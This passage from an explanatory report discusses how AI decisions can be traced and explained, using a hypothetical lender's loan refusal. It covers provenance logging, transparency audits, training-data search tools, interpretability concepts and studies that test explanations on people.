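Chen and colleagues conclude that FG-Trac leaves performance intact, and their accuracy figures support this. But their claim that sensitivity and specificity stayed within one standard deviation does not match their results. On ADHD-200, sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the model detects) rose from 89.6% to 91.8%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7. Specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly classifies) fell from 78.3% to 77.2%. Ordinary variation between training runs might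 explain these changes, but they are worth checking because software that only monitors training should ideally leave the model unchanged.

FG-Trac also has a gap at prediction, the last step of the pipeline. The paper reports that prediction takes almost exactly as long with FG-Trac as without it, because prediction produces no logs. Elsewhere the paper lists prediction outcomes among the records a user can retrieve, without reconciling the two statements. Pryce's application arrived after training, so without a separate decision log FG-Trac would have no record of her.

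### Whether an example was used and whether it mattered

FG-Trac keeps its role log and contribution scores in the same ledger, but they are different kinds of evidence. A role entry records that an event took place and is either right or wrong, while a contribution score estimates an effect, and another reasonable method could give a different number.

PROV similarly distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. If an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. W3C concludes that derivation requires a chain of usage and generation, and that the thing used must also have influenced the result.

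One clear definition of a training example's influence is the difference between the outputs of a model trained with it and a model trained without it. Suppose Larkfield removes one old loan, retrains, and finds that Pryce's score falls from 0.27 to 0.26. The loan added 0.01 to the score. Larkfield would have to train 12,000 more models to get this figure for every loan. The definition is also misleading for duplicates. If Larkfield had left two copies of a loan in its data, deleting either one would barely change the score because the other would remain, so both would appear not to matter.

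FG-Trac's formula avoids the retraining, but its scores may not match what retraining would show. In one check, a training photograph of a deer had scores between +8.85 and +12.14 with the deer it helped most, and around −1.6 with frogs, cats and horses. This is some evidence for the formula, but it is weak, since any measure of resemblance between pictures would probably produce the same pattern. A participant in ADHD-200 could learn that her record had helped the model on 22 other people and hindered it on 36. The Merkle proof attached to those figures would show that nobody had altered them since FG-Trac computed them, but not that they were good estimates.

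### Measures of traceability

Step coverage is the number of recorded steps divided by the number of steps that took place. Suppose that eight steps lead to each Larkfield decision, one after another, and that Larkfield records six of them:

| Step | Recorded? |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect the loan files | Yes |
| 2. Label each loan | Yes |
| 3. Remove duplicates | Yes |
| 4. Fill the blanks | No |
| 5. Split the table | Yes |
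| 6. Train the model | Yes |
| 7. Put the model into service | No |
| 8. Score the application and decide | Yes |

Coverage is 6/8, or 75%. But every decision depends on all eight steps, so no decision has a complete chain of records from the loan files to the answer. Starting from Pryce's refusal, the auditor can go back only one step before reaching a gap, because nothing confirms which model file was in service that day. If the first two steps were missing instead, the auditor could go back six steps, and coverage would still be 75%.

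The share of complete chains therefore needs its own measurement. Across 1,000 decisions, 75% coverage could mean that 750 have full records and 250 have none, or that all 1,000 are missing the same two of the eight steps. If each step independently had a 75% chance of being recorded, about 10% of chains would be complete (0.75⁸). Under the same assumption, Larkfield would need to record each step 98.7% of the time for 90% of chains to be complete. Both measures also depend on a correct list of steps. If an employee edited the loan table by hand and told nobody, that edit would be left out of the total number of steps, and coverage would look better than it is.

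Losses of this kind occur in practice. Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, using the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They checked whether copyright notices, which record where something came from, were kept at each step. When a dataset had a proper licence and notice, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. These figures cover only the chains that could be traced. At an earlier stage, the researchers could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models, about 26%, to any training dataset.

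An average can hide a break in the record, just as coverage can. *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a judge score the information on each contributor to a model, whether a dataset or a person, from 1 to 4 for quantity (q), accuracy (a) and freshness (f). A contributor's visibility is √(q × √(a × f)), and the model's score is the average over all contributors. In the paper's example, a model with perfect scores falls from 4 to 2.90 after a few years as staff leave and documents age. A model with perfect scores for two contributors and the lowest scores for the third, its training data, would get (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3.00. It would rank above the ageing model even though there is little information about where its data came from.

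Trying to reproduce a result from the records tests whether they are sufficient. The measure is the share of attempts that reproduce the original result within a stated tolerance. Feeding stored inputs to a stored model should give identical scores every time. Retraining the model is harder to reproduce because computers that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the sums slightly. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), this kind of variation means that nobody can recover a trained model's history by repeating the training, so the original record is the only authoritative account. If a retrained version 4 gave Pryce 0.26, the rerun would pass with a tolerance of 0.01 and fail with a tolerance of zero. An applicant with an original score of 0.199 might get a new score within the 0.01 tolerance and still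 receive the opposite decision.

Evidence of tampering is the easiest of these to obtain. With a sound hash function, practically any change to an entry after the root is published can be detected. Chen and colleagues confirmed that their logs reproduced the published roots in every run. Nobody had altered those logs, so the result shows that the check raised no false alarms, while the claim that it would catch real alterations rests on the mathematics of hashing. How often a system publishes a root also matters, since an operator can still edit entries freely before then.

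### Why an intact log can be wrong

A matching root shows that an entry has not changed since the system committed it. Larkfield's decision log could contain "on-time rent payments: 0" for Pryce and pass every check for decades. The entry correctly records what version 4 received, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a fact about her. An entry could also be false from the start. If a programmer trained on one file but logged the name of another, the entry would still pass the check.

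Omissions are harder to find. Chen and colleagues retrieved histories for all 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, which is convincing because the size of that collection is publicly known. An auditor of a private loan database has no outside count to compare with. If Larkfield trained on 500 extra loans without logging them, every logged entry would still verify. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately suppress logging before a root exists.

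Special hardware can narrow the gap. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several such systems, including AICert, which binds the training configuration, hashes of the datasets and the model's outputs into a proof anchored in the hardware. This proof could reveal that the programmer typed the wrong file name, because the hash of the named file would not match, but it could not reveal that some zeros in the right file stand for blanks. Someone has to write that down, and an auditor can confirm it only by going back to the data firm or the tenants.

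### What audits have found

The best-known audit for large general-purpose models is Stanford's transparency index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They would have agreed on about 57% if both had awarded points at random, at the rate points were awarded in the first round. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by 9.71 points on average.

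The final average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two years are not fully comparable, because 55 of the indicators are new and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

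Scores were lowest for the information an outsider would need first to trace a model. Companies earned 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquire training data and 15% for disclosing the data's basic properties, such as size and languages, where eight of the 13 earned nothing. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, and only IBM released code that others could use to train its model. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues infer that companies' own choices explain much of the variation, since the market neither forces disclosure nor prevents it.

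The index measures only what companies publish, so a company with flawless internal logs could score zero, and a high score does not prove that the published statements are true. The search for public statements is also imperfect. For the six companies without reports, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had not found for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found for 8.

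Erfan and colleagues studied a much larger sample, the 97,940 of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face that had more than 100 downloads. They used an existing program to turn each model's public information into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components and documentation. The program scores each bill of materials out of 100. It multiplies the share of fields present in each of five categories by a weight, adds the results, and deducts a percentage if important fields are missing.

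| Category | Weight | Average share present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The weighted sum is 57, and deductions bring the average to 54.31. This average overstates how well the models are documented, because every model gets 20 points for required fields, such as the document's serial number, that the program fills in itself whatever the publisher wrote. Only 38,542 models (39%) named a dataset. Nearly all had something in the description field, but Erfan and colleagues found a meaningful description in just 211. The number of filled fields is therefore a poor measure of whether anyone could trace a model from their contents.

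The choice of sample also strongly affects such results. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, 14% of which disclosed their training datasets. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) summarises an audit of 7,433 dataset cards, which found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets and 7.9% of those with no downloads. Part of the difference between 14% and 39% may be due to Erfan and colleagues leaving out unpopular models.

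### Matching a language model's output to its training text

Popularity does not guarantee disclosure, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models that their developers describe as open, and found none that came with the account of its training data that a common definition of open-source AI requires. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the training data of its OLMo language models. That allowed Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, to build a tool that searches the data for phrases in a model's answer. For one OLMo model the data runs to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tool works in five steps:

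1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each.
2. It ranks the stretches by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens, and keeps the least probable. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the test, keeps 23. This favours long and unusual phrases over ones like "in the middle of the".
3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
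4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, with rare words counting for more.

The first step uses an index prepared in advance, because reading all the data for every answer would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. On 98 real conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

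A match shows that the phrase was in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that it is correct. The same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, of which the user sees ten. The model may also have learned a fact from a paraphrase that the search cannot find, or worked out a calculation that happens to appear in the data. In one of their examples, a model solving a competition problem wrote a line of arithmetic that was in its training data word for word. The match does not show whether the model memorised the line or computed it.

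A missing match proves equally little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which interrupt the word-for-word match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace trailed a rival method by 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points on a measure of how high the true source ranks, although it did better on passages of 7 tokens.

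Evidence that a training text caused a model's output requires a comparison between models trained with and without that text. *TRAK* (2023) describes a small-scale version, in which researchers train a language model further on a set of abstracts and keep only the facts that it gets right afterwards but not before, so something in the further training must have made the difference. The benchmark then scores a tracing method on whether it finds the abstracts that state each fact, which still assumes that the model learned the fact from those abstracts. A direct test would be to remove them and train again. For a model with 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, repeating the training to explain one sentence is infeasible, and Liu and colleagues consider even the usual gradient-based estimates of influence too computationally demanding at that scale.

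## Explainability: what it means to understand a model, and how understanding is measured

Records can show which version of a model produced Joan Pryce's refusal and what data went into it. Whether people can understand that model is a separate question. The answer depends on who they are and, as Lucic and colleagues add, on what they will use an explanation for.

A clerk who answers complaints at Larkfield may have two minutes to find out why Pryce's score was above the threshold, and the table of contributions to her score is probably enough for that. A developer looking for faults in version 4 can spend a week on it, but needs to know how the model behaves across thousands of applicants, which the table does not show. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that expertise matters as well as time. An expert may prefer a larger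 model that confirms what they already know to a smaller, more opaque one. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes that makers of medical AI fill in a scorecard for each explanation method, stating its audience, its task and the model it explains.

"Version 4 is explainable" is therefore an incomplete claim. A complete claim might be that a complaints clerk using the table can tell within two minutes which feature raised a score the most. Larkfield can test this by timing a few clerks as they try it.

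### Lipton's distinctions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers were using "interpretability", their usual word for this property, for several different ideas. Three of them concern the model itself:

- Simulatability, in its strictest sense, means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
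- Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. A split in a decision tree has this property if it corresponds to a plain description, such as "debt payments above 35% of income".
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For some procedures, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

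Most later researchers use "simulatability" more loosely, to mean a person's ability to predict a model's output by any means, including a rough sense of what matters.

Lipton contrasts all three with post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without showing how the model works. People's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc, since people give reasons without examining the neural activity behind the decision. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

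A model that is readable by design needs no separate explanation method, because people can read the decision procedure itself. If Larkfield replaced version 4 with a short list of rules, it could quote those rules in its letters, and no applicant would get a reason that conflicts with how the model decided. Somebody would still have to check that applicants could understand the rules.

### Five rules, 500 rules and 3,000 weights

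Suppose Larkfield's list has five rules, which the software checks in order until one applies. At five seconds per rule, anyone can work out a decision in under half a minute. With 500 rules, the same job takes up to 42 minutes. Each rule is still a plain sentence, but rule 400 applies only to people whom the first 399 rules missed, so someone who reads it alone may misjudge whom it affects.

A decision tree with 500 endings can be much quicker to use. If it is balanced, nine yes-or-no questions lead to any ending (2⁹ = 512), and a clerk could trace Pryce's path in 45 seconds, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the model and another on the work needed for a single output. An applicant mainly needs the second, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to survey the whole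 model.

A linear model with 3,000 features requires 3,000 multiplications and additions, which would take a person over eight hours at ten seconds each. Features that are zero can be skipped, so in a model that counts words, a letter containing 60 of the 3,000 words needs only 60 steps. The weights are also harder to interpret than they look, because each one depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity, because without them vaccination is partly a proxy for frailty.

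| | 5 rules | 500 rules | Linear model with 3,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work out one output by hand | Under half a minute | Up to 42 minutes | Over 8 hours |
| Can a person hold the whole model in mind? | Yes | No | No |
| Does each part make sense on its own? | Largely | Only alongside the earlier rules | Only if the features are meaningful, and alongside the other weights |
| Will training arrive at a single solution? | Depends on how the developer chose the rules | Depends on how the developer chose the rules | Yes, if no feature duplicates a combination of others |

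The linear model does worst on the first row and best on the last, so whether it is transparent depends on the row. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lending has real cases of the same problem. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from a loan-default model that is a single equation, a product of 42 features each raised to a fitted power. The whole equation is visible, but few people could understand it. The researchers simplify it by first dropping the features with the smallest powers, which in one example leaves seven, and then replacing the remaining powers with something coarser.

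One worked example has three features, with powers of 1.4 for credit utilisation, −0.9 for months in employment and −0.4 for age. A scorecard turns these into 5, 3 and 1 points, and flags anyone with 6 or more. A tally gives each warning sign one point and flags anyone with two. A young applicant with a short employment history but low utilisation gets 4 on the scorecard and passes, but gets 2 on the tally and is flagged. Across four financial datasets, dropping features reduced predictive performance by almost nothing. The simpler rules often still classified well but no longer matched the original model closely. People in finance and in AI research rated the simplified versions as more readable, although the two groups preferred different formats.

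Neural networks can also be designed to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most of the connection weights are zero, so that a small circuit handles each simple task. Reading one circuit by hand still took about a day. The researchers saw that one circuit tracked nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. They predicted that a longer text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did make mistakes on longer lists. Correctly predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than the small size of the circuit, which the researchers call only a proxy.

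### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explainability by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. Larkfield could give its complaints clerks a batch of refusals, some of which rest on missing rent records, and count how many of those each clerk finds with and without the table of contributions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with human-written explanations. These tests give the strongest evidence, but they take up trained staff's time, and a result for complaints clerks may not hold for doctors.

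Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people performing simplified tasks. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict what a model will do. These participants are cheaper to recruit than experts, and researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as how many seconds each participant has.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a property of the explanation, such as its length, as a proxy for how well people would understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly when researchers have already tested that kind of model on people, but also when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. They add that the evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who claim their method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to a doctor's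 task.

The usual proxies count parts:

| Proxy | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | All rules are about equally hard to read | Five rules with six conditions each take longer to read than ten with one condition each |
| Tree depth | Effort depends on the longest chain of questions | In one of two equally deep trees, the first question may settle 95% of cases |
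| Number of non-zero weights | Each feature is a separate idea that the reader understands | Three weights on unexplained credit-bureau codes may be less clear than six on income, debts and the like |

*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers some evidence on tree depth, though with AI agents as the readers. The researchers trained language models to follow hidden decision rules, then had the agents try to recover the rules. Depth alone did not account for a rule's complexity. The agents' success was strongly related to how well the best rule using a single field of the data could imitate the hidden one.

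Counting the parts also doesn't show whether they are right. *Clarity* (2026) examines image classifiers that first detect named concepts in a picture and then classify it from those concepts alone. A short list of concepts is little help if the concepts are not in the picture, so the paper argues for measuring precision as well as sparsity. It compares its combined measure with the judgements of 50 people.

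### How a simulation test works

Forward simulation asks a person to predict the model's output. At Larkfield the test could run as follows:

1. A researcher picks 40 past applications, half of which version 4 approved and half of which it refused, and divides them into two equally balanced sets of 20.
2. A participant sees the six features of each application in the first set, without the model's answer, and predicts whether version 4 approved or refused it.
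3. The participant studies an explanation, such as the three rules of the surrogate tree.
4. The participant predicts the answers for the second set.
5. The researcher compares the share of correct predictions before and after the explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this before-and-after design, with both people and language models making the predictions. A control group that gets no explanation is also useful, because people may improve through practice alone.

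Balancing the sets makes it harder to score well without understanding the model. If version 4 approves 75% of applicants, a participant who always answers "approve" will be right about 75% of the time on a random sample but 50% of the time on a balanced set. A participant who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20.

The explanation must also not reveal the answer. A participant who had the table for Pryce's application could add the contributions to the average score, get 0.27 and predict a refusal without learning anything about how the model treats other applicants.

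Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, define the result as

forward accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(y̌ₖ = ŷₖ)

where N is the number of trials, y̌ₖ is the participant's prediction on trial k, and ŷₖ is the model's output. The term 1( ) equals one if the two match and zero otherwise. What really happened does not enter the formula. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study with pictures of birds, a participant who named the right species failed the simulation test if the model had named a wrong one.

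A participant may score low because they misread the explanation or because the explanation misrepresents the model. Larkfield's tree agrees with version 4 on 90% of the test applications, so even someone who applied the tree's rules perfectly would score only about 90% on a random sample.

Counterfactual simulation asks how to change the output:

1. The participant sees an application, the model's answer and an explanation.
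2. The researcher asks for a change to one feature, as small as possible, that would produce the opposite answer.
3. The researcher runs the model on the altered application.
4. The participant succeeds if the answer has changed.

A participant who raised Pryce's income by 3% would fail, because her score would still be 0.26. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes another version of the test, in which the researcher alters the input and the participant predicts the new output. This version is easier to pass by luck, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right.

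### Why understanding, trust and satisfaction need separate measures

An applicant may be satisfied with the surrogate tree's letter because it is clear and courteous, yet still misunderstand the model. Understanding a model can also give someone good reason to distrust it. If an explanation shows a clerk that version 4 treats missing rent records as missed payments, the clerk should have less trust in its refusals of tenants with missing records. A lender that measured success by trust alone would count that explanation as a failure.

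Researchers have relied heavily on asking people how they feel. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found that 60 of the 90 studies it pooled measured trust mostly with surveys and questionnaires. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who read text explanations from a language model alongside charts rated their understanding and trust higher. Neither rating measures whether they could better predict the behavior of the model being explained. According to *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), earlier comparative work found that perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy.

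People's stated trust also differs from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who consulted the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

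*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures reliance through behaviour. It compares explanations that give a single value that would change the result with explanations that give a range of such values. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. But more reliance is an improvement only if the model is right. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, even when these were wrong.

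*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that sorts each case by whether the user trusted the prediction and whether it was correct. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are correct, and a doctor accepts 90, including 75 of the correct ones. Then 83% of the predictions the doctor accepted were correct (75/90), and the doctor accepted 94% of the correct predictions (75/80). For a colleague who accepted all 100, these figures would be 80% and 100%. A questionnaire might show that the colleague trusts the system more, but it could not show that five of the ten extra predictions the colleague accepted were wrong.

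Objective measures of understanding can also have weaknesses. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) separates understanding, trust, performance and reliance. It tests one part of understanding by comparing the three features that a user considers most important with a ranking from SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method. If SHAP ranks the features incorrectly, users who have learned that ranking will still score well.

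### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments on these questions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so on those apartments any differences between these groups could come only from how the model was presented.

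After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of the price. Simulation error was the gap between the guess and the model's prediction, and deviation was the gap between the participant's own estimate and the model's prediction. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction was far too high.

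People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. They followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following it would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. They did report slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is another case where people's ratings did not match their behaviour.

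People who could see the model's weights corrected its mistake on the apartment with three bathrooms less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, reproduced both main results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause. In both experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers used this to calculate the weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1.1 million when the model predicts $1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Transparency made no meaningful difference to this measure, but people who saw the model's weights now caught its mistakes better than in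 the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, a note that pointed out the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. These results suggest that the weights had overloaded people, so they failed to notice the odd number of bathrooms.

The participants were lay people recruited online, so the results may not apply to professional valuers. But the results do show that an explanation can help people simulate a model without helping them detect its errors, and can even make them worse at detecting errors.

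### Two studies from 2026

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the true weights of a model, but post-hoc explanations are often only partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors harm understanding. They showed 200 participants wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A line belonged to class A if it contained a particular peak and to class B if it contained a particular valley, but random peaks and valleys elsewhere hid the relevant one. A coloured overlay marked the part of the line that had supposedly decided the class. For one group, the overlay was in exactly the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch.

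Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it.

| Share of the overlay in the right place | Average accuracy of predictions | Participants who stated the rule correctly | Share who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | Not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
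| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the people with the two worst overlays had learned almost nothing, yet well over a third of them thought they understood the AI. The correct overlay showed people where to look but didn't show them what to look for. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near chance, so the average is a poor summary of how the group did.

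Only 12 of the 23 good predictors could also state the rule in words. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the overlay without grasping the rule, and some may have found the pattern hard to describe. Ratings of the explanation correlated at best moderately with accuracy when the overlay was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and in most cases hardly at all when it wasn't. A firm that doesn't know how accurate its explanations are therefore has little reason to trust its users' ratings of them.

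The drop from 100% to 85% was too uncertain to interpret. The study used only one kind of overlay and an artificial task, so it can't establish what accuracy a credit explanation would need. Everyone received some overlay, so it also doesn't show whether a bad one is worse than none.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared three formats for explaining a model. They trained neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six attributes. Their 340 participants saw a surrogate of the network in the form of a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of both. Each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the test. Participants did 40 forward trials and 40 counterfactual trials, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory.

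Neither format was better overall. With the explanation on screen, people predicted the mushroom network better from rules than from weights (78.7% against 65.6%). From memory, they predicted the wine network better from weights than from rules (72.3% against 63.9%). Accuracy with rules fell by more than ten percentage points on both tasks when people had to rely on memory, while accuracy with weights did not change significantly. A lender whose applicants read a letter once and later act on what they remember might do better to explain its decisions with weights, at least if the model is close to linear.

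Counterfactual trials were much harder. For wine, participants changed the network's answer in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. The failures were not entirely the participants' fault, because people who had learned rules tended to change values cautiously, and a value just past a threshold in the tree may still be on the wrong side of the network's own boundary.

In this study, the researchers gave some participants simpler explanations (a tree of depth two, or three non-zero weights) and others more complex ones (depth three, or six weights), and found no significant effect of complexity. The differences in complexity were small and the groups averaged only about 28 people, so the result does not show that complexity is harmless, but it does show that proxies such as tree depth and the number of weights can change while understanding stays about the same. The results also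 apply only to people who can read such displays, since another 300 recruits failed a comprehension check and did not take part.

### How few papers test their claims on people

Studies that test explanations on people are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used phrases that suggested tests with people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Those 128 papers were 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the whole set.

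The 0.7% figure is probably too low. A paper that ran a user study but did not mention it in the abstract would not have been among the 253. The 18,254 may also include papers that only apply an existing method and so have no new one to test. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five evaluated their methods with users, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise their figure only to 7%.

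The quality of the 128 tests was uneven. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some tests used only two or three experts. Many measured satisfaction at best, because they did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Some papers without a test argued that their models were explainable by design and so did not need testing. People who saw all eight weights of the apartment model performed poorly, which is a good reason to reject that argument.

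### When a proxy is good enough

A strong argument for proxies is that experiments on people are slow and hard to repeat. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents invent 467 new kinds of readable model, which had to be scored along with 16 existing models. The paper used 200 questions about what a model would predict, which features mattered to it, and which input would produce a given output. A language model answered them using only a printed description of each model. Scoring all 483 models on the 157 questions that the agents had not used during development takes about 76,000 answers. At one minute per answer, people would need more than 1,200 hours, and they would answer less carefully as they tired.

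This approach also allows comparisons that simple counts do not. Tree depth has no meaning for a linear model, but the same questions can be used to test both trees and linear models. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the questions and a leading black-box model passed 17%. One of the new models passed 71% while predicting almost as accurately as the black box.

Singh and colleagues were designing models for AI agents to read, so language models were part of the intended audience. They also tested whether their models were useful in practice, and agents equipped with them did 8% to 73% better on a data analysis test. For human readers, the same score would be an untested proxy for understanding. A language model can do arithmetic with 20 weights that most loan applicants could not. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that a language model can also sometimes predict an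 output without using the explanation, in which case the score provides no information about the explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a reader with human limits, including forgetting, making errors and trading accuracy for speed. Its average accuracy across twelve experimental conditions closely followed that of their participants on forward trials (a correlation of 0.91) and less closely on counterfactual trials (0.72). But they had fitted the program to those same participants, so it still needs to be tested on new people and new explanations.

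Using a proxy is therefore defensible if somebody has checked it against people, for the same kind of explanation, audience and task. Larkfield could test letters with three, five and seven rules on a few hundred applicants, find the length beyond which the applicants' predictions get worse, and have software reject longer letters. Proxies are also reasonable for discarding hopeless explanations early, since nobody needs an experiment to rule out a letter with 500 rules. Larkfield would need to repeat the check with people if it switched from rules to weights, wrote for auditors instead of applicants, or used the letters for a new purpose. In the first two apartment experiments, for example, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, but seeing the weights did not make people better at correcting its mistakes.

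## Fidelity as agreement between a surrogate and the black box

Fidelity, the agreement between a surrogate and the black box, is easier to measure than people's understanding because it doesn't require human participants. Measuring it only requires running both models on the same set of inputs, but the result depends heavily on which inputs are used.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Researchers began extracting rules from neural networks in the late 1980s, because networks often predicted well but nobody could read what they had learned. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the usual ways of measuring them:

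- Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules give the same answer as the network.
- Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency means that rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

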